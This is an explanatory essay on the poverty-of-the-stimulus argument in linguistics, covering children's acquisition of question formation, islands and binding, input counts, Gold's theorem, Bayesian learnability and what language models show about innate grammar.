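# Language models, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and whether values can be learned from data alone

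## The argument that children could not learn grammar from what they hear

According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, children end up knowing more about the grammar of their native language than the speech around them could have taught them, so some of that knowledge, or some bias towards it, must be innate. The American linguist Noam Chomsky developed the argument in the 1960s and 1970s and named it in 1980. It became the main support for linguistic nativism, the view that the capacity for language depends on innate structure specific to language. Empiricists reply that general learning from experience is enough.

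Nativists and empiricists agree that children are born with abilities that help them learn language. The philosopher Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, describes empiricist theories in which these include finding patterns, reading other people's intentions, and attending to things together with someone else. Empiricists deny that any of these abilities exists only for language. Both camps can explain why a kitten in an English-speaking household never learns English.

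### The argument in five steps

For a long time almost nobody wrote the argument out. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, listed thirteen different claims about children and their surroundings, which authors mixed as they pleased before announcing that nativism followed. Later writers took more care. Allowing for differences of wording, Dupre and Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, give an argument that comes to this:

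1. **Target knowledge.** Adult speakers of a language know a particular rule of its grammar.
2. **Rival generalisations.** Other rules fit nearly everything a child hears just as well, and a learner with no knowledge specific to language has no reason to pass them over.
3. **Finite input.** A child hears a limited number of sentences, and the ones that would eliminate the rivals are missing or very rare.
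4. **Reliable success.** Children settle on the right rule all the same, and practically all of them do.
5. **Innate bias.** So something other than the input steers them to it, and that something is innate and specific to language.

Dupre separates two claims in the last step. The first is that if the input cannot explain the child's success, something innate must. The second is that this innate thing serves language alone. Nativists about language need a further argument for the second claim, because the innate thing might be a general preference, say for patterns with parts nested inside other parts, that also serves vision or planning. Machine learning researchers call such a preference a prior, or an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it sees the data, or beyond what the data support. In those terms, the dispute is about which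 priors a child needs.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Experiments with children address target knowledge and reliable success by showing whether children know the rule and from what age. Counts of sentences in recorded speech address finite input. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from what data, helps with the rival generalisations by distinguishing those that more data would rule out from those that no amount of data would. Computer models that learn from text also bear on the rivals. A model trained on far more language than any child encounters can show that general learning eventually finds the rule, but only a model trained on a child-sized corpus also tests the finite-input step. Experiments with artificial languages, in which researchers decide exactly what the input settles and what it leaves open, reveal the priors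 that the models start with. These priors matter for the final step because a model's success is weak evidence against innate bias if its designers unwittingly built in the same bias.

Nativists need only one sound case, while empiricists must answer every case that nativists bring. Pullum and Scholz were careful to argue only that linguists had not done the work needed to show that the input is poor, and they left open whether nativism is true.

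### Which *is* goes to the front?

Nativists most often cite the example of the English yes/no question. To turn *The boy is ill* into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as *is*, *can* or *will*) to the front, giving *Is the boy ill?* A child who hears thousands of such pairs might conclude that English speakers move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or that they move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question here because *The boy is ill* has only one auxiliary.

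*The boy who is sleeping is ill* has two auxiliaries. The first-auxiliary rule picks the *is* inside *who is sleeping* and produces *Is the boy who sleeping is ill?*, which no English speaker accepts. The main-clause rule correctly produces *Is the boy who is sleeping ill?* Only sentences with an auxiliary or other finite verb inside the subject as well as one in the main clause distinguish the two rules. Such sentences in the input are direct positive evidence for the main-clause rule because they follow it and rule out the first-auxiliary rule.

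Chomsky thought the first-auxiliary rule was simpler. It only requires a child to keep track of the order of words, which people do in many other tasks. The main-clause rule requires the child to group words into phrases and find where the subject ends, however long the subject is. Linguists call this kind of rule structure-dependent. If children had only general learning abilities, they should try the simpler rule first and make the corresponding mistakes until they heard the crucial sentences that showed it was wrong.

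In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) looked for those mistakes in thirty children aged three to five. They had each child question a character called Jabba, with a typical prompt telling the child to ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. The prompt kept the word order of a statement, so the child had to rearrange the words to form the question. No child made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, and Crain and Nakayama concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

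The word *unerringly* can mislead, because the children got many questions wrong. Yang and colleagues give the success rate in this experiment as 38% for the younger group, up to 4 years 7 months, and 80% for the older one. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, cite another study in which accuracy was only about 65% at six to seven years. A frequent mistake is to say the auxiliary twice, as in *Is the crocodile who's hot is eating?* When both auxiliaries are *is*, you cannot tell from a doubled question which one the child copied to the front. So the experiment is good evidence that children of this age do not follow the first-auxiliary rule in its plain form, but much weaker evidence about how they came to avoid it. The youngest child was 3 years 2 months old and had already heard millions of words. Even Legate and Yang (2002), who defend the nativist conclusion,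 grant in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that nobody can prove that children never consider the wrong rule.

Ambridge and colleagues propose that children build questions by combining simple frames, without ever looking for a movement rule. On their account, a child who hears many questions like *Is the bird cleaning?* learns the frame *Is [thing] [action]ing?*, and from phrases like *the cow who's small* learns the frame *the [thing] who's [property]*. Since the second frame describes a thing, it fits into the first, so the child can produce *Is the crocodile who's hot eating?* without ever having heard a question of that type. Both patterns occur in speech to children. In recordings of twelve two- to three-year-olds, the researchers found about 1,300 questions of the form *Is X doing something?*, but only 17 noun phrases of the exact form they searched for.

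They tested the proposal with 122 children aged four to six. Over five sessions, half the children practised both ingredients, while the other half practised the simple questions with plain phrases such as *the small cow*. The two groups then did about equally well on the complex questions, although the first group repeated the auxiliary less often. Many of the children had apparently mastered complex questions before the training, which left little room for improvement. The proposal remains possible but has little direct support. It matters to the larger argument because, if it is right, simple questions are indirect evidence about complex ones. Indirect evidence is input other than direct examples from which a learner could infer the rule, such as related constructions or the absence of forms that a rival rule predicts.

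### Islands, binding and *wanna*

Three further phenomena recur in the debate. Islands, which the linguist John Ross described in 1967, are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. A speaker can turn *Maria said that Tom broke the vase* into *What did Maria say that Tom broke?* But nobody turns *Maria cried because Tom broke the vase* into *What did Maria cry because Tom broke?*, although the meaning would be clear. The clause beginning with *because* is an island, and so are relative clauses and clauses beginning with *whether*.

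Binding concerns what words such as *himself* and *herself* can refer to. In *The boy said the girl likes herself*, the reflexive refers to the girl. *The boy said the girl likes himself* is ungrammatical because a reflexive must refer to something in its own clause, and the boy is outside it. Most sentences with a reflexive mention only one person or thing it could refer to, so they don't help a child discover this rule.

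*Wanna*-contraction is the oddest of the three. *Who do you want to kiss?* can become *Who do you wanna kiss?*, but *Who do you want to kiss you?* cannot become *Who do you wanna kiss you?* In the second question, *who* is the subject of *kiss* and started out between *want* and *to*. On the standard analysis, the gap it left there blocks the contraction.

Islands and *wanna* contraction make a different and stronger case for nativism than yes/no questions do. A child could in principle hear a yes/no question that reveals the right rule, but correct sentences don't show which sentences are forbidden, and parents seldom explain the prohibitions. Pullum and Scholz set such cases aside as absence of the stimulus rather than poverty, and suspected that linguists had misdescribed what children learn. On their view, a child who learns constructions one by one has no overly broad generalisation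 to correct.

Children take years over all this, as the scores that Yang and colleagues collected from older experiments show:

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions with two auxiliaries | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55% (3 to 4 years) | 93% (4 to 5 years) |
| Islands: adjunct clauses, such as *after* clauses | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) |
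| Binding | 58% (4 to 4½ years) | 89% (6 to 6½ years) |

For *wanna*, one study found adult-like judgements by 3 years 11 months, though children keep making errors in their own speech after that. The tasks differ from row to row, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the phenomena by difficulty. The rise with age is equally consistent with the empiricist view that children are still learning and the nativist view that an innate system matures or that small children have trouble with long sentences.

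The step about target knowledge can also fail, because adults may have no settled rule for children to learn. Linguists long used the word *one*, as in *I like this red ball and you like that one*, to argue that children know without being told that *one* stands for *red ball* and not just *ball*. Yang and colleagues left this example out of their tests, partly because adult speakers in a pilot study disagreed about it.

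### How rare are the crucial sentences?

On the input children receive, Chomsky claimed, without giving figures, that a person might go through much or all of his life without encountering a sentence that distinguishes the two rules for questions. Pullum and Scholz noted that this fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If such sentences were that rare, some adults might have learned the wrong rule without anyone noticing.

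Pullum and Scholz then looked for crucial sentences. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson had already pointed to one in William Blake's poem "The Tyger", *Did he who made the Lamb make thee?* Pullum and Scholz found one within the first fifteen questions in a corpus of the *Wall Street Journal*, another in an Oscar Wilde comedy, two in a script of the television series *Mork and Mindy*, and three in a single recording of a two-year-old called Nina with her caregivers, including *Where's the other dolly that was in here?* They counted questions with *where*, *how* and similar words because these also move an auxiliary to the front.

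Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many crucial questions a child hears. Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who followed 42 American children from age one to three, estimated that children in the poorest group had heard about 10 million words by their third birthday. At four words an utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those questions are crucial, the child has heard 7,500 of them. Pullum and Scholz asked whether 750 would not be enough, in case the 1% rate was ten times too high.

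Legate and Yang replied in the same journal issue that the existence of such sentences doesn't show that children hear enough of them, and proposed a way to estimate how many would be enough. English-speaking children learn by about their third birthday that a sentence needs a subject. The evidence for this comes from sentences such as *There is a man at the door*, where *there* refers to nothing and only fills the subject's place. Such sentences made up 140 of the 11,214 adult sentences that Legate and Yang sampled, or 1.2%. Dutch and German children learn the position of the verb at about the same age, and the sentences they need for this also make up roughly 1.2% of what they hear. A child who learns the question rule from the input by that age should therefore need to hear the crucial questions at about the same rate.

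The actual rate is far lower. In all 56 of Nina's recordings, Legate and Yang found 14 crucial sentences among 46,499, all questions with a word like *where* or *what*. In the recordings of a boy called Adam, they found 4 among 20,372. Neither set of recordings contains a crucial yes/no question of Chomsky's type. Ambridge and colleagues report that the psychologist Brian MacWhinney found only one in a search of about three million utterances to children.

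Legate and Yang give their rates, 0.068% and 0.045%, as shares of questions, but the 1.2% is a share of all sentences. Measured against all sentences, Nina's rate is about 0.03% and Adam's about 0.02%. This widens the gap, since 1.2% is forty times Nina's rate and sixty times Adam's. But any of these rates, applied to Pullum and Scholz's poorest child, gives roughly 340 to 750 crucial questions by the age of three, and the upper end is the figure Pullum and Scholz had offered as cautious. The two sides were closer on the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagreed about whether a few hundred examples in three years would be enough, and in 2002 neither side had a way to find out.

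The yardstick is questionable because it assumes that the rule for subjects and the rule for questions are equally hard to learn, and that only direct evidence counts towards either. If children can learn the question rule by combining simpler patterns, as Ambridge and colleagues suppose, the frequency of crucial questions matters far less.

Yang and colleagues have since counted again, in a corpus of 100 million words that they assembled to resemble what a child encounters up to early adolescence. By their count, direct evidence for the question rule made up about 0.22% of the sentences and direct evidence for binding about 0.067%, and there was none for *wanna*. The figure for questions is about seven times Nina's, but the two are not comparable. The researchers wanted to remove every crucial sentence from the corpus, so they wrote a filter that erred on the side of removing too much. For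 binding, for instance, it removed any sentence in which two nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive. Also, 62% of the corpus is written text, which has longer sentences than talk with a toddler. Their percentages are therefore best read as upper limits. Legate and Yang's rates are closer to what a small child hears, though they come from conversations with only two children.

More examples of the crucial questions would not fully settle the matter. Dupre reports an objection from Howard Lasnik and Jeffrey Lidz, who call such evidence largely irrelevant. *Is the boy who is sleeping ill?* shows that a speaker may move the main-clause auxiliary, but it does not rule out moving the other one. It is therefore compatible with a third rule, which allows speakers to move any auxiliary. Dupre replies that this is a new poverty argument, different from the one Chomsky made. A learner could reject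 the third rule too, by noticing that nobody ever says *Is the boy who sleeping is ill?* and taking its absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical.

### Millions of words against trillions

Yang and colleagues give three estimates of how much speech a child hears in the first five years: 15 to 55 million words from Hart and Risley's work, 10 to 35 million from a later study, and 6 to 60 million from a review published in 2023. Much of the spread is real variation between households. Hart and Risley estimated that a child of professional parents hears 30 million words by the age of three, three times as many as a child in a family on welfare. Customs also differ. Dupre cites work on Samoan families and the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, who rarely or never treat infants as partners in conversation, and whose children learn to speak without any sign of delay. The nativist argument has to hold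 only for the child who hears least, so Legate and Yang insist that the evidence must be reliably available to every child.

The largest recent language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*. A child who heard 7 million words a year, the top of the usual range, would need about a million years to hear ten trillion tokens.

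### Why language models entered the debate

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Engineers start with random numbers, feed in a stretch of text, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next word. They then adjust the numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability, and repeat this across the whole corpus. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers use examples, feedback or rewards to shape the model's behaviour so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The evidence about grammar comes mostly from pretraining, while post-training matters more for questions about conduct.

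Nobody writes rules of grammar into such a network, yet after pretraining it almost always produces grammatical sentences. Researchers can also test it in finer detail than they can test a three-year-old. They give it a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, and check whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. If a general learner picks up the main-clause rule from text alone, then at least one learner doesn't need an innate rule, and the second step of the argument, that only knowledge of language would lead a learner to reject the rival rules, looks too strong.

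A language model that learns grammar from text can show that grammar is learnable without innate knowledge, but only under two conditions that the language-model researchers Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman set out in 2022. The model must not make up for its lack of innate knowledge with an advantage that children don't have, such as a million years' worth of reading. Its design also must not already favour the right kind of rule. Most current models use the transformer, an architecture whose central mechanism links words that are far apart in a sentence, and this may give them a head start. Even a model that meets both conditions shows only how grammar could be learned, not how children learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the model may tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without using the rules that people use.

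Researchers disagree sharply about the worth of this evidence. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models are the best existing theory of language and that they refute the case for innate grammar. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them useless for linguistics because they need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas a child's language grows from very little. That objection is strongest against models trained on trillions of words, and much weaker if a model can learn from the tens of millions that a child hears, as some now partly do.

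Moral nativists have used the same form of argument to claim that children make moral judgements nobody taught them, and that part of morality must therefore be innate. If enough text can substitute for an innate grammar, could it also substitute for the evolved social mechanisms through which humans come to have values?

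## Learning theory: when more data can replace a built-in bias

Pullum and Scholz thought that a few hundred crucial sentences might teach a child the rule for English questions, and Legate and Yang thought they would not. Neither side had a theory of how much evidence a learner needs. Mathematicians had worked on that problem since the 1960s. E. Mark Gold published the best-known result in 1967, and many cognitive scientists took it to show that no amount of listening is enough.

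### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. His learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order and with any number of repetitions, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. Nobody corrects the learner or tells it that a sentence is ungrammatical. After each sentence, it guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes its guess, though it need not know that it has succeeded. Gold called this identification in the limit. A family of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the family, whatever the order of the sentences.

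Some families of languages are not learnable in this sense, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof. The proof uses languages whose only word is *ha*. Language 1 has the single sentence *ha*, language 2 also has *ha ha*, language 3 adds *ha ha ha*, and so on. One more language, the unlimited one, contains every sentence in all the others.

Every possible learner fails on at least one language, because a speaker can choose sentences that fool it. The speaker recites language 1 until the learner guesses language 1, then language 2 until the learner guesses language 2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the speaker stays with the current language forever, and the learner never identifies it. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the speaker ends up reciting every sentence of the unlimited language while the learner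 changes its guess infinitely often.

The theorem covers any family that contains such an endless chain of growing languages together with the language that combines them all. Even quite simple types of grammar generate such families. Children do learn their languages, apparently from correct sentences alone, so nativists concluded that something innate must limit children to a narrower range of possible languages.

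Johnson shows that both camps have misread the theorem. Some critics thought it concerned the complexity of individual languages, but a learner that always guesses English "learns" English. Others replied that children have helpful biases, such as a preference for simple rules, but the proof applies to every learner, whatever its biases, and only a smaller family of candidate languages makes a difference.

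The nativist inference is flawed because Gold's learner and a child face different tasks. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible order of sentences, including orders chosen to mislead it, whereas a child has to cope only with normal speech. But Gold's learner has unlimited time, while a child hears only about 4.3 million sentences, according to one estimate that Johnson cites. A family of languages could therefore be learnable for children but not for Gold's learner, or the other way round. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is correct but has never caused a problem for anyone's calculator.

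### Learners that weigh probabilities

In Gold's set-up a learner can't rely on what people usually say, because the trickster can arrange the sentences at will. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) notes that negative results in this area often depend on texts "precisely designed to mislead any putative learner". Gold himself allowed that limits on the order of sentences might be what makes language learnable, and he proved one such case. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that his 1967 paper shows a learner can identify any computable language if a computable process of a certain kind produces the sequence of sentences.

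In 1969, the computer scientist James Horning took a different approach by assuming that each sentence comes independently from a fixed probability distribution. His learner gives every grammar an initial probability, which is higher for shorter grammars. It multiplies this by the probability that the grammar assigns to the sentences it has heard, and prefers the grammar with the highest product. Horning proved that such a learner can learn, from correct sentences alone, grammars that build sentences out of nested phrases.

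What people say depends on what someone said just before, so real sentences are not independent draws. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) therefore assumes only that some computable process, with an element of chance, produces the speech. Its learner considers every computer program that could have produced what it has heard. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. The learner predicts the next word from this weighted mixture.

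They proved a limit on how often such a learner can go wrong. Let *K* be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the language with its probabilities. Over an endless stream of speech, the learner is expected to predict a word that the grammar forbids at most *K* / 0.69 times, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Its expected error rate over the first *n* words is therefore at most *K* / (0.69*n*). If a language took a million bits to specify, for example, the learner would be expected to make at most 1.44 million such errors in all. Its expected error rate would be at most 14% over the first 10 million words and 1.4% over the first 100 million.

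This does not contradict Gold's result, because Chater and Vitányi use a weaker standard for learning. Their learner has to agree with other speakers about sentences that somebody might actually say, but it does not have to identify the language exactly, so it may disagree with them about a sentence ten billion words long. Any two native speakers probably also disagree about infinitely many sentences.

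The result has serious, acknowledged limits. No computer or brain can carry out the learner's calculation exactly, and nobody knows how much an approximation loses. The proof about grammatical errors assumes that the learner hears no ungrammatical sentences, and it describes the long run, so it does not guarantee that the learner is finished by the age of five. *K* also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing that language changes the length of every shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, which makes no difference over an endless corpus but may matter a great deal over a childhood, as Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) acknowledge in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*. A learner whose internal code makes English-like grammars short to write has a prior in favour of them.

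Kodner and colleagues build their reply on these limits. To their knowledge, every proof that some learner can acquire all computable languages requires an infeasible amount of time and data. They argue that learning within limits of time and data always needs a restricted set of hypotheses, and that the mathematics therefore supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They are right about the need for restriction, and some of their opponents agree. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, complain that arguments from the lack of correction ignore that learning is probabilistic, but in an earlier book they recommended restricting the learner to classes of grammar that it can feasibly learn. However, the mathematics doesn't show whether the restriction has to be specific to language.

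### How much evidence outweighs how much bias

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how data and priors trade off. For two competing rules it takes a simple form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how strongly the learner favours the first rule over the second before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly it does so afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first rule is correct, divided by its probability if the second is. When a learner hears several independent sentences, their likelihood ratios multiply.

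Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the wrong rule for forming questions, which moves the first auxiliary, and that each crucial sentence, such as *Is the boy who is sleeping ill?*, is ten times more probable under the right rule. The ratio is finite because the learner might take the sentence for a slip of the tongue. One crucial sentence reduces the odds against the right rule to 100,000 to one, and six make them even. After nine, the learner favours the right rule by a thousand to one. If one sentence in 10,000 is crucial, the learner needs about 60,000 sentences to reach even odds. The poorest child in Pullum and Scholz's estimate, who hears 2.5 million utterances in three years, would hear that many in less than a month.

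In general, the number of sentences needed for even odds is the logarithm of the prior odds against the right rule, divided by the product of the share of crucial sentences and the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The table shows the effect of changing one of these quantities.

| Prior odds against the right rule | Likelihood ratio of a crucial sentence | Share of crucial sentences | Crucial sentences needed | All sentences needed |
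|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million to one | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 |
| A trillion to one | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |
| A million to one | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| A million to one | 1.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1,390 | about 14 million |
| A million to one | 10 | 1 in 3 million | 6 | 18 million |
| A million to one | 1 | any | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The data needed to overcome a bias grows with the logarithm of that bias, so even an enormous bias requires little extra data. A learner that starts a million times more biased against the right rule needs only twice as many sentences. Weak or rare evidence increases the data needed much more.

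This helps with the disagreement between Pullum and Scholz on one side and Legate and Yang on the other. The recordings of the child Nina contain about three crucial sentences in 10,000, all of them questions with words like *where* and *what*. At that rate, a learner would hear six in about 20,000 sentences. Yes/no questions of Chomsky's type are far rarer. MacWhinney's search found one in about three million utterances, the rate in the fifth row. At that rate, hearing six would take 18 million sentences, several times what a child hears while learning the language. So a few hundred crucial sentences are plenty for an ideal learner that assumes *where* questions and yes/no questions follow the same rule, but a learner that treats them separately would hardly ever hear a relevant sentence. Whether children treat the two as one construction depends on their priors.

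The prior odds in these examples are invented because nobody has measured a child's. Real children also lose track of long sentences, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. If a learner cannot represent the right rule, the odds against it are infinite and no evidence will help.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about language models trained on trillions of words. The logarithm of the odds a learner can overcome grows in proportion to its data. If a child's input is enough to overcome odds of a million to one, a learner with a million times more data can overcome odds of 10^6,000,000 to one. So a large model could start with far worse priors than any child and still arrive at the right grammar.

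### Evidence from sentences that nobody says

Islands and *wanna*-contraction seemed to make a stronger case for nativism than questions did, since correct sentences don't show which sentences are forbidden. But a probabilistic learner can notice what is missing. English speakers contract *is* in *He's taller than she is*, but they don't say *He is taller than she's*. A permissive grammar would allow the contraction everywhere, while a strict one would forbid it at the end of a clause. Both allow *than she is*, but if contraction were possible there, people would presumably use it some of the time, say 20%. The permissive grammar then gives *than she is* a probability of only 80%, while the strict grammar gives it 100%. Each *than she is* that the learner hears therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the strict grammar by 1.25, and 62 of them outweigh prior odds of a million to one against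 it.

Bayesian researchers use the size principle to compare hypotheses. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each new example favours the one that allows fewer possibilities, because the other spreads its probability over more of them. Hsu and colleagues reach the same result using code length. Adding a restriction makes the grammar longer but shortens the code for each sentence, so after enough sentences the total code is shorter. A restriction that takes 20 bits to write down corresponds to prior odds of about a million to one against it.

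The size principle also answers Lasnik and Lidz's objection that *Is the boy who is sleeping ill?* doesn't rule out a rule that lets speakers move any auxiliary. Under that rule, perhaps half of such questions would take the form *Is the boy who sleeping is ill?* If so, each correct question a child hears doubles the odds against the rule, and twenty are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one in its favor. By Legate and Yang's own counts, a child hears hundreds of these questions by the age of three.

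Gold's learner can't use missing forms as evidence. In Chater and Vitányi's example, an English speaker who has heard *went* thousands of times and never heard *goed* can safely conclude that *goed* is wrong. But Gold's learner must also succeed in a language where *goed* is correct and first appears after a billion uses of *went*. Johnson therefore separates two problems that people often confuse. Missing forms can explain how children avoid grammars that are too permissive, but Gold's theorem still applies.

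A form's absence is evidence against it only if the learner can tell how often it would occur if it were allowed. If the permissive grammar predicts the contraction on 1% of occasions instead of 20%, the learner needs about 1,375 examples instead of 62. Hsu and Chater (2010) estimated how much input a learner would need for various restrictions, including the limits on contracting *want to* and the rule that allows *give the library a book* but not *donate the library a book*. Their estimates depend on how complicated the restriction is, how often the forbidden form would appear if it were legal, and how often the occasion arises. Using collections of adult speech and writing to approximate what a learner hears, they estimated that learning would take from a few months to more than a lifetime, depending on the restriction.

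To test these estimates, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi asked 200 native speakers of English to judge sentences that illustrate fifteen of the restrictions. The less input a restriction should take to learn, the more strongly people preferred the grammatical version (the correlation was 0.67). If the restrictions were innate, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern. But the evidence is only a correlation across fifteen constructions, and the estimates assume an ideal learner and depend on how the researchers wrote the grammars. A nativist can still point to any restriction that speakers agree on but that would take more than a lifetime to learn.

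### Learning that sentences have phrases

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether a learner could discover from speech to children that sentences consist of nested phrases, which nativists most often suppose to be innate knowledge. Their ideal learner could represent three kinds of grammar: a list of memorised sentence patterns; a linear grammar, which builds a sentence by adding one element after another; and a phrase-structure grammar, in which a unit such as a noun phrase can appear in different places and contain other phrases. The learner had no initial preference for phrase structure in language. It used Horning's method to find the grammar that best balanced shortness with a close fit to the speech.

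The researchers gave the learner transcripts from CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children, with each word replaced by its part of speech, so that *eagles can fly* becomes noun, auxiliary, verb. The learner preferred the phrase-structure grammar after as little as a few hours of conversation. A list of the sentences fits them perfectly but becomes enormous, while a phrase-structure grammar is more compact because it can describe noun phrases once and use the description for both subjects and objects. Although the transcripts contained no questions of the crucial type, the preferred grammar could handle them and the best linear grammars could not.

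If the learner is deciding whether English has phrases, nearly every sentence is relevant as indirect evidence, rather than one in 10,000. Perfors and colleagues concluded that a learner may need less data to learn the abstract principle than to learn all the particular rules that depend on it. They did not claim that children learn this way. They assumed their learner could represent phrase structure, and argued that people use similar structures outside language, such as family trees and plans.

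Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues replied in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011) that this does not address the original problem, because a language can have nested phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. To show that children learn to prefer structure-dependent rules, one would have to let the learner choose between structure-dependent and first-auxiliary rules in both linear and phrase-structure grammars. Perfors and colleagues did not run that comparison, and Berwick and colleagues say its outcome is open. Rules that turn statements into questions make a grammar shorter, but they may also let it produce many sentences that nobody says.

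Their other objection concerns meaning. *Can eagles that fly eat?* means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though that would be a sensible question. Speakers follow this restriction even when the excluded meaning is more natural. *Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?* can only be about a hiker who lost and whom somebody kept walking in circles, not about a hiker who was lost and kept walking in circles. Perfors and colleagues' learner saw strings of parts of speech without meanings, so it could not have learned this restriction.

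The objection about rules is logically correct, but it has less force against a grammar without movement rules. The winning grammar generates questions directly, and the wrong form isn't among them. The objection about meaning is stronger. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal learner could in principle learn which meanings go with which sentences from enough sentence-meaning pairs, because missing pairs are evidence just as missing sentences are. But this requires a child to work out from the situation what a speaker means, and it leaves open how many pairs a child would need.

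### Scarcity and underdetermination

Berwick and colleagues' favourite comparison is with honeybees. A forager dances in the hive to show the direction of food relative to the sun. To do this, and to navigate under cloud, bees need to know where the sun is at each hour of the day. The biologists Dyer and Dickinson let young bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first overcast morning, the bees still found the food, and they danced as though the sun were on the opposite side of the sky from where they had always seen it, which was roughly right.

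Seeing the sun on another thousand afternoons would not have taught the bees where it is in the morning, because many paths across the sky match in the late afternoon but differ at nine in the morning. Every afternoon observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those paths, so the odds stay where the prior put them. This is underdetermination, in which rival hypotheses fit all possible data of a given kind equally well. Only a prior or a different kind of data can settle such a case, and one clear morning might have been enough for the bees. Under scarcity, informative data exist but the learner meets few of them, so more data of the same kind can make up for the shortage.

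Under the size principle, missing forms carry information, though often only a little. Much of what looked like underdetermination in language, such as the limits on contraction, is therefore a scarcity of data, which more data can fix. More data still help at the likelihood ratio of 1.01 in the table, but not at a ratio of exactly 1.

Sentences alone can't settle some questions about language. Johnson describes two toy grammars that both generate strings with an even number of *a*'s. One adds each new pair at the end and the other wraps it around what is already there, so *aaaa* has the structure [[aa]aa] in the first and [a[aa]a] in the second. If the two give every string the same probability, no list of strings can reveal which grammar a speaker uses. Chater and Vitányi's theorem therefore guarantees that the learner's predictions will be right, but not that the learner will find the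 speaker's grammar. In real languages the structure affects the meaning, so evidence about what people mean can help. Written text contains some of this evidence, because people answer questions and explain themselves.

A language model that learns a rule from text does so either because the text supports that rule over its rivals or because the network was biased towards it from the start. Experiments with artificial languages can separate these two explanations. The discussion of evolved drives covers whether human writing also leaves people's preferences underdetermined.

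### Is training a childhood or an evolutionary history?

All these comparisons assume that training a language model corresponds to a child's learning. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that it corresponds to evolution instead. In their analogy, the possible settings of the network's parameters are the population, each small adjustment is a mutation, the training text is the environment, and success at predicting the next word decides what survives. They treat the network's design as a "digital genome" that limits which solutions training can reach. They estimate that a person would need 2,855 years of nonstop reading to get through the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and they compare this to an evolutionary timescale.

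If they are right, the success of large models shows that a long process of trial and selection can produce a system with innate knowledge of grammar, which nativists already believe about human evolution. It no longer shows that a child could learn grammar without such knowledge. The fully trained model would then correspond to something like a newborn. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro therefore predict that a trained model should learn a human language that was absent from its training data from relatively few examples. An invented language that breaks the principles common to human languages should be as hard for the model to learn as it is for people.

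The analogy between pretraining and evolution fails in several ways. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, whereas the training algorithm calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error. Training also continuously changes a single network rather than a population. Most importantly, a genome's capacity is limited. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and a newborn knows none of the English vocabulary, idioms and facts that a trained model stores. So if pretraining corresponds to evolution, it also corresponds to childhood learning, and one cannot tell from the finished model which of its knowledge belongs to each.

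The way engineers develop networks may be a better match for evolution than training is. Kodner and colleagues observe that engineers constantly adjust the layers and settings of their networks. This produces many variants, and the successful ones survive. Over the years, such selection could have built a bias towards human language into the designs without anyone intending it.

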